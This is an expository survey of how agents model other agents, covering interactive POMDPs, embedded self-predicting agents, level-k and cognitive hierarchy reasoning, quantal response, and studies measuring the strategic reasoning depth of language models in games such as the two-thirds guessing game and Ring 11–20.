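Bob's next action may depend on what he has observed, which depends on the state of the world. So even if Ann sees everything he does, she has to keep track of what he believes as well as what is true to predict him. The usual starting point is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a model of a single agent that can't see the whole state of its world. It consists of sets of states, actions, and observations, and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each new state after an action, the observation function O gives the probability of each observation in the new state, and the reward function scores actions in states.

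The agent's belief is a probability for each state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates this belief by

P_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s) × T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the old states s. The sum predicts where the world has moved, and O corrects the prediction in the light of the observation. The resulting belief summarises everything relevant in the agent's history, so the agent can forget the individual observations.

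*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) illustrates belief updating with the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The payoff is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening for a growl, which indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Ann starts out believing that the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. One growl from the left raises her probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door would still have an expected payoff of −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected payoff to about 6.7.

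Bob now plays at the same doors as Ann. Whenever either player opens one, the game places the tiger behind a random door again. Ann could treat Bob as noise by assuming that he opens each door 10% of the time on every turn. Her earlier evidence would then count for less each turn because the tiger may have moved, and two growls from the left would raise her belief that it is there to only 0.95. The bigger problem is that the 10% is fixed, so however long she plays with Bob, she learns nothing about when he is likely to open a door.

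### The interactive POMDP

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's solution is to let Ann's belief range over *interactive states*, each of which combines a physical state with a model of Bob that is either *subintentional* or *intentional*. A subintentional model predicts Bob's actions without giving him any goals. It might be a coin toss, a fictitious-play count or a small finite-state machine. An intentional model gives Bob beliefs, preferences and abilities, and assumes that he chooses rationally. It is a type in Harsanyi's sense, and Ann can use it to predict Bob's actions by solving his decision problem.

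Suppose Ann knows that Bob's belief is 50:50. She listens and hears a growl from the left but no creaking door. She updates her belief in four steps.

1. **Predict Bob's action.** At 50:50, opening a door would earn Bob −45 on average and listening costs him only 1, so he listens.
2. **Predict the change in the world.** Nobody opened a door, so the tiger stays where it was.
3. **Predict what Bob observed, and update his belief.** If the tiger is on the left, Bob hears it on the left with probability 0.85 and now gives the left 0.85. Otherwise he has misheard, and gives it 0.15. If the tiger is on the right, the chances are reversed.
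4. **Correct for her own observation.** A growl from the left is 0.85 likely if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 likely if it is on the right, so she reweights each combination accordingly.

Her new belief covers both the tiger and Bob's opinion of where it is:

| | Bob gives the left 0.85 | Bob gives the left 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| **Tiger on the right** | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

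Ann now thinks the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 and that Bob leans left with probability 0.745. These two beliefs are linked because both players are listening to the same tiger. If she treated them as independent, she would give the top left cell a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.72.

In general, if m is a model of Bob, the update is

P_new(s′, m′) ∝ Σ P(s, m) × P(b | m) × T(s′ | s, a, b) × O(o | s′, a, b) × Q(m′ | m, b, s′),

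where the sum runs over the old states, the old models and Bob's possible actions. Q is the probability that Bob's model changes from m to m′, given what he is likely to observe in the new state. The formula relies on two assumptions about autonomy. Ann can't see Bob's model directly, and she can change his beliefs only by changing something that he observes. The first assumption fails for a software agent that can read another's prompt.

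Modelling Bob in more detail improved Ann's predictions in the tiger game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe a case in which she starts with no idea what Bob believes, then hears a growl and no creak. With two turns left, she can predict that he will listen with probability 0.966, whereas the noise model would still give 0.8. If she hears a creak, she can infer that the tiger has probably moved and that Bob will spend the next two turns listening. With one turn left, modelling Bob gave her no advantage over treating him as noise. With two, she did better because she could account for his different behaviour on the last turn, and with three she also gained from tracking his beliefs.

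### The cost of nesting

In this example Bob has beliefs only about the tiger. A cleverer Bob would also have beliefs about Ann, including what she believes about him, and this nesting could continue forever. Agents can't compute infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the depth. A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. The level-0 model is an ordinary POMDP, which a level-1 Ann can solve to predict Bob's action.

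An agent of level l that considers M models at each level has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models per level, that means about ten POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP exactly over a finite number of turns is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size. With unlimited turns, no algorithm can solve every POMDP. Even with all this computation, an agent of any finite level can fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

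Ann can't avoid this by rewriting the problem as one large POMDP and using standard software. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) explain in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* that the transition function would have to describe how Bob's nested beliefs change, and that defining it would require solutions to his decision problems. They instead approximate the beliefs with an *interactive particle filter*, which replaces Ann's distribution with a sample of concrete guesses, or particles. Each particle pairs a physical state with a model of Bob. The filter moves every particle forward by simulating what Bob does and sees. It then weights each particle by how well it fits Ann's observation and draws a new sample in proportion to the weights. Because Bob's belief is also a set of particles, the filter has to call itself at every level of nesting to update it.

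The method concentrates computation on likely situations, and in tests it needed less than a regular grid over the possible beliefs. The computation required still grows exponentially with depth. With 100 particles at each level, two levels require 10,000 and three require a million. The filter also doesn't reduce the number of possible futures that Ann has to plan for. She can make six observations on each turn of the tiger game, so three turns produce 216 sequences. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce this number by planning only for a sample of likely observations, which eases the problem substantially but doesn't remove it.

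### One model that includes the agent itself

In an interactive POMDP, Ann has beliefs about Bob and, if her beliefs are nested deeply enough, about his beliefs about her, but she chooses her own behaviour from outside the model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the agent inside the model. This agent has beliefs over *universes*. Each universe gives a probability for every possible sequence of the agent's own actions and percepts (its observations and rewards), so it describes how the agent behaves as well as how everything else responds.

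The agent updates its belief twice per turn. After it takes action a, it multiplies the weight of each universe u by u(a | h), the probability of that action under u. After it receives percept e, it multiplies the weight by u(e | h, a). It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Earlier agents learned only from their percepts, but this one also treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in.

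Self-prediction can also reduce how much planning an agent needs to do. The agent can use its model to predict what would happen if it took each available action and then behaved as usual, and pick the action with the best predicted result. These choices become part of the history the model learns from, so its later predictions take the improvements into account. Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that plans only a few steps ahead eventually acts as well as one that plans without limit.

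The design matters most when an agent meets others like itself. In one example, two copies of an agent repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that they are copies. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They care only about the current round. Each starts with some probability that the other is an identical copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same pool. Cooperating yields 1 more than defecting if the other is a copy, and 1 less if the other is independent. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence of what the other will do should therefore cooperate once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

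Suppose each agent starts with a probability of 0.3 that its partner is a copy, and that half of the policies in the pool would defect in the first round and half of those would defect again in the second. Both agents defect in the first round. An independent partner would have done the same only half the time, so the probability of a copy rises to 0.46. After a second matching defection it reaches 0.63, and from the third round on both cooperate. If the starting probability is too low, however, they defect forever and never observe anything that shows this was a mistake.

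Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if the agent's initial beliefs about itself and its surroundings are independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. The gain comes entirely from a prior that links the two. They justify such a prior by simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents can be described by specifying the agent only once. A linked prior can also speed up learning. If an agent considers 1,000 equally likely policies for itself and is certain that its partner runs the same one, its total prediction error over a history of any length is at most about 10 bits. With separate beliefs about itself and its partner, it would consider a million combinations, and the limit would be about 20 bits. These are upper limits, and the actual errors under the two priors are sometimes equal.

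An agent that can predict its own actions still needs a decision theory to settle whether it should cooperate with its copies. Meulemans and colleagues adopt *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the universe it is in. They chose it partly because it permits cooperation between copies, and partly because present-day predictive models estimate what tends to accompany an action rather than what it causes. A designer who agrees with Aumann could keep the same beliefs over universes but have the agent ignore the evidence from its own action when it compares options.

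The single model also differs from the earlier designs in that its main division is between the agent and everything else. In the general version, "everything else" includes both the physical world and the other agents. To predict what happens when it gets a new partner but keeps the old machine, an agent still needs hypotheses that describe the partner and the machine separately. The version for repeated games has a separate policy for each player, but the agent already knows the payoffs and sees every action, so it faces almost no environmental uncertainty.

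No computer can run the universal agent that the full theory describes. The agent considers every computable universe and favours those with short descriptions. It must also consider universes that contain agents as powerful as itself, because the convergence results require the true universe to be among its hypotheses. To avoid an endless regress of predictions about predictions, the theory relies on idealised devices such as a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Some reflective oracles can be approximated more and more closely by a process that never ends, but this is far from a usable algorithm.

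Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents could be a practical counterpart to an ideal predictor, because it would return a prediction directly, without simulating agents that simulate each other. Language models already predict sequences of actions and observations, but developers typically use that ability only as a starting point for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improves a policy from past results instead of using the model to forecast how other agents will change. A trained network will make mistakes that an ideal predictor would not, so a few steps of explicit reasoning about what each agent expects of the other may help. This reasoning gives the network no new information, but the extra computation can bring its prediction closer to the one its evidence supports.

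## How to model the depth of other agents' reasoning

An agent that predicts others by simulating their reasoning has to decide how many steps of reasoning to expect from them. Nash equilibrium, game theory's usual assumption, removes the need for this decision by assuming that every player's beliefs about the others are correct. Behavioural economists have developed models in which players reason for only a few steps or choose with some error. Researchers now use the same models to measure the strategic reasoning of language models.

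### Why equilibrium is a poor default

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees this, no guess above about 44 makes sense either, and the argument continues down to 0, the only equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that groups of people typically average between 20 and 35. If the others average 30, the target is 20, and an agent that assumed equilibrium and guessed 0 would lose to anyone who guessed between 1 and 39.

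Equilibrium predicts behavior better in some other games. When people decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them, the number who enter is very close to the equilibrium prediction, even if they play only once. Guesses also move towards the equilibrium of 0 when the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly. Camerer and colleagues attribute the failures of equilibrium predictions to players' mistaken beliefs. Strangers have had no chance to correct such beliefs by playing together, so an agent has little reason to assume equilibrium at a first meeting.

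### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Level-k reasoning starts from a level-0 player, who does not think about the others at all. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on:

a_k = BR(a_(k−1)),

where a_k is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for the best response. In the guessing game, level-0 players who pick at random average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. These figures ignore the small effect of one player's guess on the average of a large group.

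A level-3 player believes that everyone else is at exactly level 2, which is a strange belief for a careful reasoner. In the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues, a player who reasons k steps allows for all the lower levels and knows their relative sizes. If f(h) is the true share of players who reason h steps, this player's belief is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)], for h below k.

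A player gives no weight to others who reason as many steps as she does or more. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the limits of working memory and by people's overconfidence about their relative skill. They also assume that f, the distribution of reasoning steps across players, is Poisson, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, where the only parameter, τ, is the average number of steps.

With τ = 1.5, the shares of players who reason 0 and 1 steps are 0.223 and 0.335. A two-step player rescales these to 0.4 and 0.6, expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. The same calculation gives 23.9 for a three-step player.

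| Steps of reasoning | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A population that follows the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 guesses about 33.5 on average, so the winning number is about 22.3. Deeper reasoners in the hierarchy guess close to that number, while level-k guesses keep falling towards 0 as k rises. In this population, a level-4 player who guesses 9.9 loses to a level-2 player who guesses 22.2. Reasoning further helps only if the agent also has a good estimate of how far the others reason.

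*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) combines level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in one formula. A k-step player's belief g_k(h) about the share of h-step opponents is proportional to p^(k−h) × f(h). The number p, between 0 and 1, measures how well the opponents a player sees represent the population. It is low, for instance, when a leaderboard shows mostly players of similar skill. The formula gives the cognitive hierarchy at p = 1 and approaches level-k as p approaches 0. In between, a player best-responds as if the population's average depth were τ/p. With τ = 1.5 and p = 0.5, a three-step player acts as if the average were 3 and guesses 20.6. Ebrahimi and colleagues find that low visibility can make the deepest reasoners do worse than moderate ones.

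The two models can also make qualitatively different predictions. In the market-entry game, suppose level-0 players enter half the time. Level-1 players then enter if the market has room for more than half of the players. Level-2 players expect only those markets to be crowded, so they stay out of them, and level-3 players enter them again. Level-k therefore predicts that entry jumps at one market size, but in experiments entry rises smoothly with the market's capacity. Camerer and colleagues count this against level-k, although they find that it fits data about as well as the other model overall.

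### Quantal response

Players can also make mistakes. A *quantal response*, or noisy best response, gives every action some probability and gives better actions more:

P(a) = exp(λ × EU(a)) / Σ exp(λ × EU(b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b and λ measures how precisely the player responds to expected payoffs. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will hunt the stag with probability 0.7, so that the stag is worth 7 to her and the hare 6. If λ is 0, she picks either with equal probability. She picks the stag 73% of the time if λ is 1 and 95% of the time if λ is 3. The value of λ depends on the units of payoff, so an estimate from one game carries over to another only if both use a comparable scale.

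In a *quantal response equilibrium*, everyone responds noisily and has correct beliefs about the noise. Camerer and colleagues point out that this keeps equilibrium's correct beliefs but weakens best response, while the cognitive hierarchy keeps best response but weakens the assumption of correct beliefs. With λ = 1, the stag hunt has one quantal response equilibrium in which about 98% of choices are stag and another in which almost none are, so Ann still has to guess which applies. The cognitive hierarchy makes a single prediction. A level-0 Bob picks stag half the time, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so players who reason one or more steps take the hare. With τ = 1.5, 22% of players don't reason at all, and half of them hunt the stag, so only 11% of all players do. At best, that prediction suits a first meeting, since the groups that Dal Bó and colleagues compared had diverged widely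 after a few rounds.

An agent can combine the models by giving each level its own noisy response. Camerer and colleagues found that adding noise improved the fit only a little in most of the games they studied. Noise also helps with prediction, because a level-k model without it gives zero probability to most actions, and a single unexpected move would then rule out every level the agent had considered.

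### How deeply people reason

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) studied a game in which people tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Teo (2026) reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the mean first guess was 36.7. This mean lies between a cluster of guesses at about 22 to 33, which correspond to levels 2 and 1, and a smaller cluster around 50 and above. An agent that expected everyone to guess about 37 would therefore be wrong about most individuals, even though it predicted the average correctly.

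Across 24 data sets from guessing games, Camerer and colleagues estimated a median τ of 1.61. They suggest 1.5 as a default for new games because values between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games of several kinds. In four of five data sets, replacing the Poisson assumption with a separate parameter for the share of each level improved the fit by less than 1%. Results from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 2006 two-person guessing games suggest a similar depth. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite Kader and Lee's replications of these games, in which people reasoned at fewer than two levels and reasoning-tuned language models at close to three.

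The default of 1.5 fails badly in the two-player version of the two-thirds game. The lower number always wins there, so 0 can never lose, and players can work this out in one step of reasoning. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 78% of people, everyone above level 0, will choose 0. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) cites an experiment in which about 10% of 132 students and 36% of 130 professionals with training in game theory chose 0. People may miss a step that is easy in the model, and training can change how many of them miss it.

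### The anchor, and beliefs about the opponent

Every level-k prediction depends on what level-0 players do, but the theory doesn't specify this. Camerer and colleagues call the assumption that these players choose uniformly at random a placeholder that later work could relax. If level-0 players guessed 75 instead of 50, a guess of 33.3 would indicate level 2 instead of level 1. In Teo's study, the largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.4 at every setting of output randomness. That is less than a third of a step from 50, but it is also two steps down from 100, the starting point of the textbook argument for equilibrium. We can't tell from the guess alone whether the model reasoned part of a step from 50, reasoned two steps from 100, or merely repeated a familiar calculation.

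In many games the anchor is also hard to choose. Zhang and Sarkar derive it by asking what a player would do if every bonus that depends on the opponent were guaranteed. This gives the largest possible request in one of their games and a bid of zero in another. Their rule is consistent, but real opponents may not follow it. An agent that is unsure of the anchor should keep several candidates.

The depth a player shows may also depend on whom she thinks she is playing. Ebrahimi and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Alaoui and Penta in which people weigh the benefit of further reasoning against the effort it takes. In that model, a player's own depth and her belief about the opponent's depth can both change with the stakes and with what she knows about the opponent, and a later experiment tested the two separately. A player who could reason five steps but expects level-1 opponents will guess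 22.2, just as a level-2 player would. Her guess reflects her belief about that group, so an agent that stored "level 2" as a fixed trait would mispredict her when she met a group of game theorists.

### When two depths produce the same action

An agent can infer another agent's depth of reasoning from its behaviour only if different depths lead to different actions, which isn't the case in many familiar games. In the stag hunt, agents at every level above 0 take the hare. In the two-player guessing game, agents at every level above 0 should choose 0. Trencsenyi and colleagues converted guesses in that game into levels with the formula 50 × (2/3)^k. The language model GPT-4o scored 3.69, with a mean guess of 11.2, and human students scored 0.84. But GPT-4o never chose 0, even though a single step of reasoning is enough to find that answer, so its high score can't mean that it reasoned almost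 four steps. By its own count of the perspectives in its reasoning, it took 2.27 steps on average.

In Zhang and Sarkar's bargaining example, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to claim everything that remains. A level-1 player therefore claims what a level-0 player left, and a level-2 player claims what the level-1 player left, which is what the level-0 player claimed. An observer can't tell a level-2 player from a level-0 player, however many games the players complete.

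They define a game as *level-K distinguishable* if no two levels from 0 to K lead to the same action:

a_j ≠ a_k whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K.

In a game with finitely many actions, the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat, so K is always limited. If the sequence contains n different actions, a test can distinguish at most the n levels from 0 to n − 1, which means at most two levels in a two-action game.

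Zhang and Sarkar adapted three known games to meet the condition and built a new one, Ring 11–20.

| Game | Payoff | Actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | A player requests 50 to 70 and receives it, plus 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for requesting 1 less | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10; the higher bidder wins 12, and each gets 6 in a tie | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
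| Nash demand | Players demand 1 to 20 and receive their demands if these total at most 20; otherwise the lower demander gets 80% of the demand and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, then 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive their numbers, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

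The first three sequences change by a constant step almost throughout, so a player could work out level 1 and extend the pattern without simulating anyone. This shortcut fails in the ring game. If both neighbours choose 11, choosing 18 earns 18 + 3 = 21, which is more than choosing 8 (8 + 10 = 18) or 20 (20). The sequence therefore jumps from 11 to 18, while a player who kept subtracting 3 would choose 8. After level 9 the sequence returns to 20, so the game can distinguish levels 0 to 9.

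### Being told a level and inferring it

Zhang and Sarkar tested four language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, against opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the prompt omitted this description, but the model could call a tool that returned 30 of the opponent's past actions. The researchers drew these actions from a quantal response with λ set to 1, 3 or 10 and payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The correct action was always the one for the level directly above the opponent's. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of model, game, opponent and condition. The table gives the percentage of correct actions when the model was told the level and when it had to infer the level from histories with λ = 10, which were the clearest.

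| Model | Modified 11–20: told / inferred | All-pay auction: told / inferred | Nash demand: told / inferred | Ring 11–20: told / inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

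When told their opponent's level, three of the models were right in 71% to 93% of trials, including in the ring game, where extending a pattern fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse, but it was within one level of the target in at least 91% of trials in every game. It got each best response right but stopped one step early against deeper opponents. The prompt described levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language and named levels 4 to 9 explicitly, so the experiment can't separate the effect of greater depth from the effect of the change in wording.

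When the models had to infer the level, accuracy held up in the modified 11–20 game, fell in the ring game for every model except Sonnet, and collapsed in the other two games. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer the level from past play reduces accuracy sharply and unevenly.

Part of that collapse comes from the scoring. Zhang and Sarkar count an action as correct if it is the best response to the opponent's most likely action. But the opponent's actions are noisy, so a different action can have a higher expected payoff. Under their sampling formula, a level-5 opponent in the all-pay auction bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. Against this opponent, the "correct" bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average, while a bid of 7 earns 3.9. In the Nash demand game, the "correct" demand against a level-5 opponent is 14, which earns 5.5 on average, while a demand of 12 earns 8.4.

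A model that replied as well as possible to the histories in these examples would therefore miss the target by one level in the auction and by two in the demand game. The looser scores, which count an error of one level as correct, fit this explanation. With histories, accuracy on this measure rises to between 77.5% and 89.5% in the auction but stays at or below 6% in the demand game. Replying as well as possible to the histories may also explain an odd result in the modified 11–20 game. Against level-9 opponents, the correct request is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default. A level-9 opponent requests 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns 68.3 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70.

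These calculations make low accuracy in the auction and the demand game weak evidence that the models misjudged their opponents, though they don't prove that the models reasoned this way. Comparing the payoffs that the models earned would be more informative. The two conditions also treat level 0 differently. The prompt describes a level-0 player who takes one particular action, but the histories show level-0 players choosing at random, which can completely change the best reply. In the auction, the best bid is 1 against someone who always bids 0, but 10 against someone who bids at random.

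Zhang and Sarkar had a separate language model check whether each transcript of a model's written reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the player's own choice. With histories, all four models were more accurate in trials where the transcript did. Qwen's accuracy was 29.6% in those trials and 12.4% in the rest. But Sonnet described its opponent this way in only 6% of trials and was still the most accurate overall with histories, so such descriptions may accompany easier trials rather than cause success.

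### Do language models hold a fixed level?

Other studies suggest that language models reason to the same depth whoever they face. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play 15 two-player games against each other for 30 rounds. They fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to the choices. The average level-k depths ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 and barely changed with the opponent. When the prompt included the results of earlier rounds, the averages rose to between 1.03 and 1.54. Conversations with an adviser, played by another copy of the model, lowered the estimates for five of the six.

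Without memory, the prompt contained nothing about the opponent's behaviour, so a model had no basis for adjusting its depth. The results with memory are more relevant, and there the variance across opponents was still below 0.1. DeepSeek's variance of 0.075 with memory means a typical deviation of about 0.27 around an average of 1.46, so its depth was less stable than the small variance suggests. *CHBench* also found that levels 3 and 4 predicted nearly identical play and concluded that higher levels add nothing. But some of its games have only two or three actions, which is too few to separate those levels by Zhang and Sarkar's condition.

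Teo makes the stronger claim that language models are static players that retrieve a level of reasoning associated with a type of game and stay at that level. The evidence for static play comes mainly from a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Each player receives 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player therefore earns the most by keeping every token, but the group earns the least if everyone does this. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. In groups of Qwen 2.5 models, average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

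The largest model did respond to stated information. When Teo told it the others' average contribution, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, as many people do. It also contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But it generally contributed as before when it knew that a round was the last. Teo concludes that it recognised the type of game without reasoning backwards from the end.

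Flat contributions are weak evidence that the models never updated their beliefs. Each group consisted of similar agents, and a player who roughly matches the others has no reason to change while the others' contributions hold steady. Falling contributions among people reflect fairness and disappointment as well as depth of reasoning. The finding may also not extend to stronger models, since Teo notes that more capable ones defect in the last round.

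### Recursion or extrapolation

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that improve with experience are reasoning about others or continuing a trend. In the game, 50 agents each decide whether to join a project. An agent who joins receives a private value plus β for every participant, minus a public price. In equilibrium, an agent joins if its private value is above a cutoff that depends on the current price, not on earlier ones. The researchers therefore presented the same six prices in different orders. Agents that reason from the structure of the game should do equally well in any order, while agents that extrapolate should do better when prices follow a trend.

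With rising prices and β = 0.25, three rounds of history reduced GPT-5's typical distance from equilibrium from 6.2 participants to 0.8. When β was 0.75, so that each agent's payoff depended more on the others, the distance fell from 11.1 to 5.6. When prices alternated up and down in shrinking swings and β was 0.75, six rounds of history reduced it only from 18.7 to 13.9. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the models behave more like extrapolators.

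Their own results are less uniform. When prices jumped in a widening pattern and β was 0.25, the agents' distance from equilibrium fell from 17.2 to 3.3 with three rounds of history, although there was no steady trend to extend. The comparison is also problematic because the distance for agents with no history ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 across the price orders at the same β. These agents can't know the order, so it should not have affected them. The range suggests large variation between runs or some other difference between the conditions.

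The benchmark also assumes that every agent plays the equilibrium. The agents without history did not, and an agent whose partners depart from equilibrium has good reason to learn from their past participation. An agent that uses history may therefore still be reasoning carefully about others. A better test would compare each agent's choice with the best response to what the other agents actually did.

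### Familiar games with the labels removed

Models may also have memorised the answers to well-known games. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* with Qwen3.5-9B, which solved named textbook games perfectly. They gave the model randomly generated zero-sum games, presented only as tables of numbers, and asked for both players' equilibrium policies. The model had four attempts per game, and an answer counted as a success if the two players together could gain little by switching to their best responses. It succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. A simple rule that picks the action with the best worst case succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28%. Showing the model three solved examples reduced its success rate in two-action games to 10%.

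Training changed this considerably. After Nie and colleagues trained the model on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of games with five, or 33% on the first attempt. It almost never solved random games with twelve actions. But when they hid a three-action game inside a twelve-action one by adding options that no sensible player would choose, the trained model succeeded in 95% of cases. This required discarding bad options for both players, which is close to the step-by-step reasoning that level-k describes. These tests measure whether a model can find an equilibrium, not how deeply it thinks an opponent reasons. But they do show why success in a famous game is poor evidence of reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar cite a similar finding by Georgousis and colleagues that models kept playing the textbook answer after changes to the payoffs had made it wrong.

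### Where the studies agree and conflict

According to the studies, a model can score well in a familiar game without reasoning strategically, and models often respond sensibly to a belief about other players once they have one. Teo's largest model adjusted to stated contributions, and the four models in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment usually computed the best response correctly when they knew the opponent's level. Choosing the belief is harder, as it was for Ann.

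The studies conflict on whether models can only recall a level of reasoning. The ring game results are hard to explain by recall, because the game was new and its sequence breaks the obvious pattern. In the modified 11–20 game, all four models changed their actions with the opponent's history and were right in at least 80% of trials, which also counts against a fixed level. Differences between the models probably explain much of this conflict. *CHBench* and Teo tested older models, and *CHBench* told its models to reply with a single number and no explanation. Zhang and Sarkar tested 2026 models that reasoned at length before acting. Nie and colleagues also used a recent but small model, and asked it for exact probabilities in a strict format instead of a single action.

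In these experiments, language models' depth of reasoning varied with the model, the wording of the prompt and the information available, so the results don't support a standard depth like the 1.5 steps that Camerer and colleagues suggest for people. A designer whose agent will meet unfamiliar language models should therefore spread the agent's initial belief over several levels, anchors and amounts of noise. That belief can also include equilibrium play, since a capable opponent may have computed or remembered it.

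## How to infer another agent's policy from its behaviour

An agent can start with a range of possible policies for another agent and narrow them down by watching it act. It can count the other agent's past actions, update the probabilities of a fixed list of types, or use a predictor that learned from earlier interactions. These methods can work well against an opponent with a fixed policy. But game theorists have proved that when the opponent is also learning, even ideally rational players may be unable to predict it accurately. Language models also sometimes make little use of what they can infer about an opponent when choosing their own actions.

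### Counting past actions

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, Ann best-responds to the frequencies of Bob's past actions. If he has hunted the stag in 14 of the past 20 weeks, she estimates p at 0.7 and hunts it too. If Bob draws his action from the same distribution every week, her estimate gets closer to p as the weeks pass.

If Bob copies Ann's last move, a single frequency can't describe his policy. Ann needs one count of his moves for the weeks after she hunted the stag and another for the weeks after she took the hare. She could condition on more of the past, but the number of counts grows quickly. Two players with two actions each produce four possible outcomes a week, so a memory of five weeks requires 4^5 = 1,024 separate distributions, and Ann would need almost 20 years of hunting to see each five-week history once.

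Albrecht and Stone describe methods that automatically choose what to condition predictions on. One of these, by Chakraborty and Stone, uses the shortest stretch of recent history that gives nearly the same predictions as the longest stretch considered. At a first meeting, an agent has no counts and needs another basis for its predictions. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method for poker starts with a model of equilibrium play and gradually shifts it towards the opponent's observed action frequencies.

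### Updating a belief over types

An agent with a good list of types, or candidate policies, can learn faster than one that counts how often the other agent takes each action, because a single action can be evidence for or against a whole policy. Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

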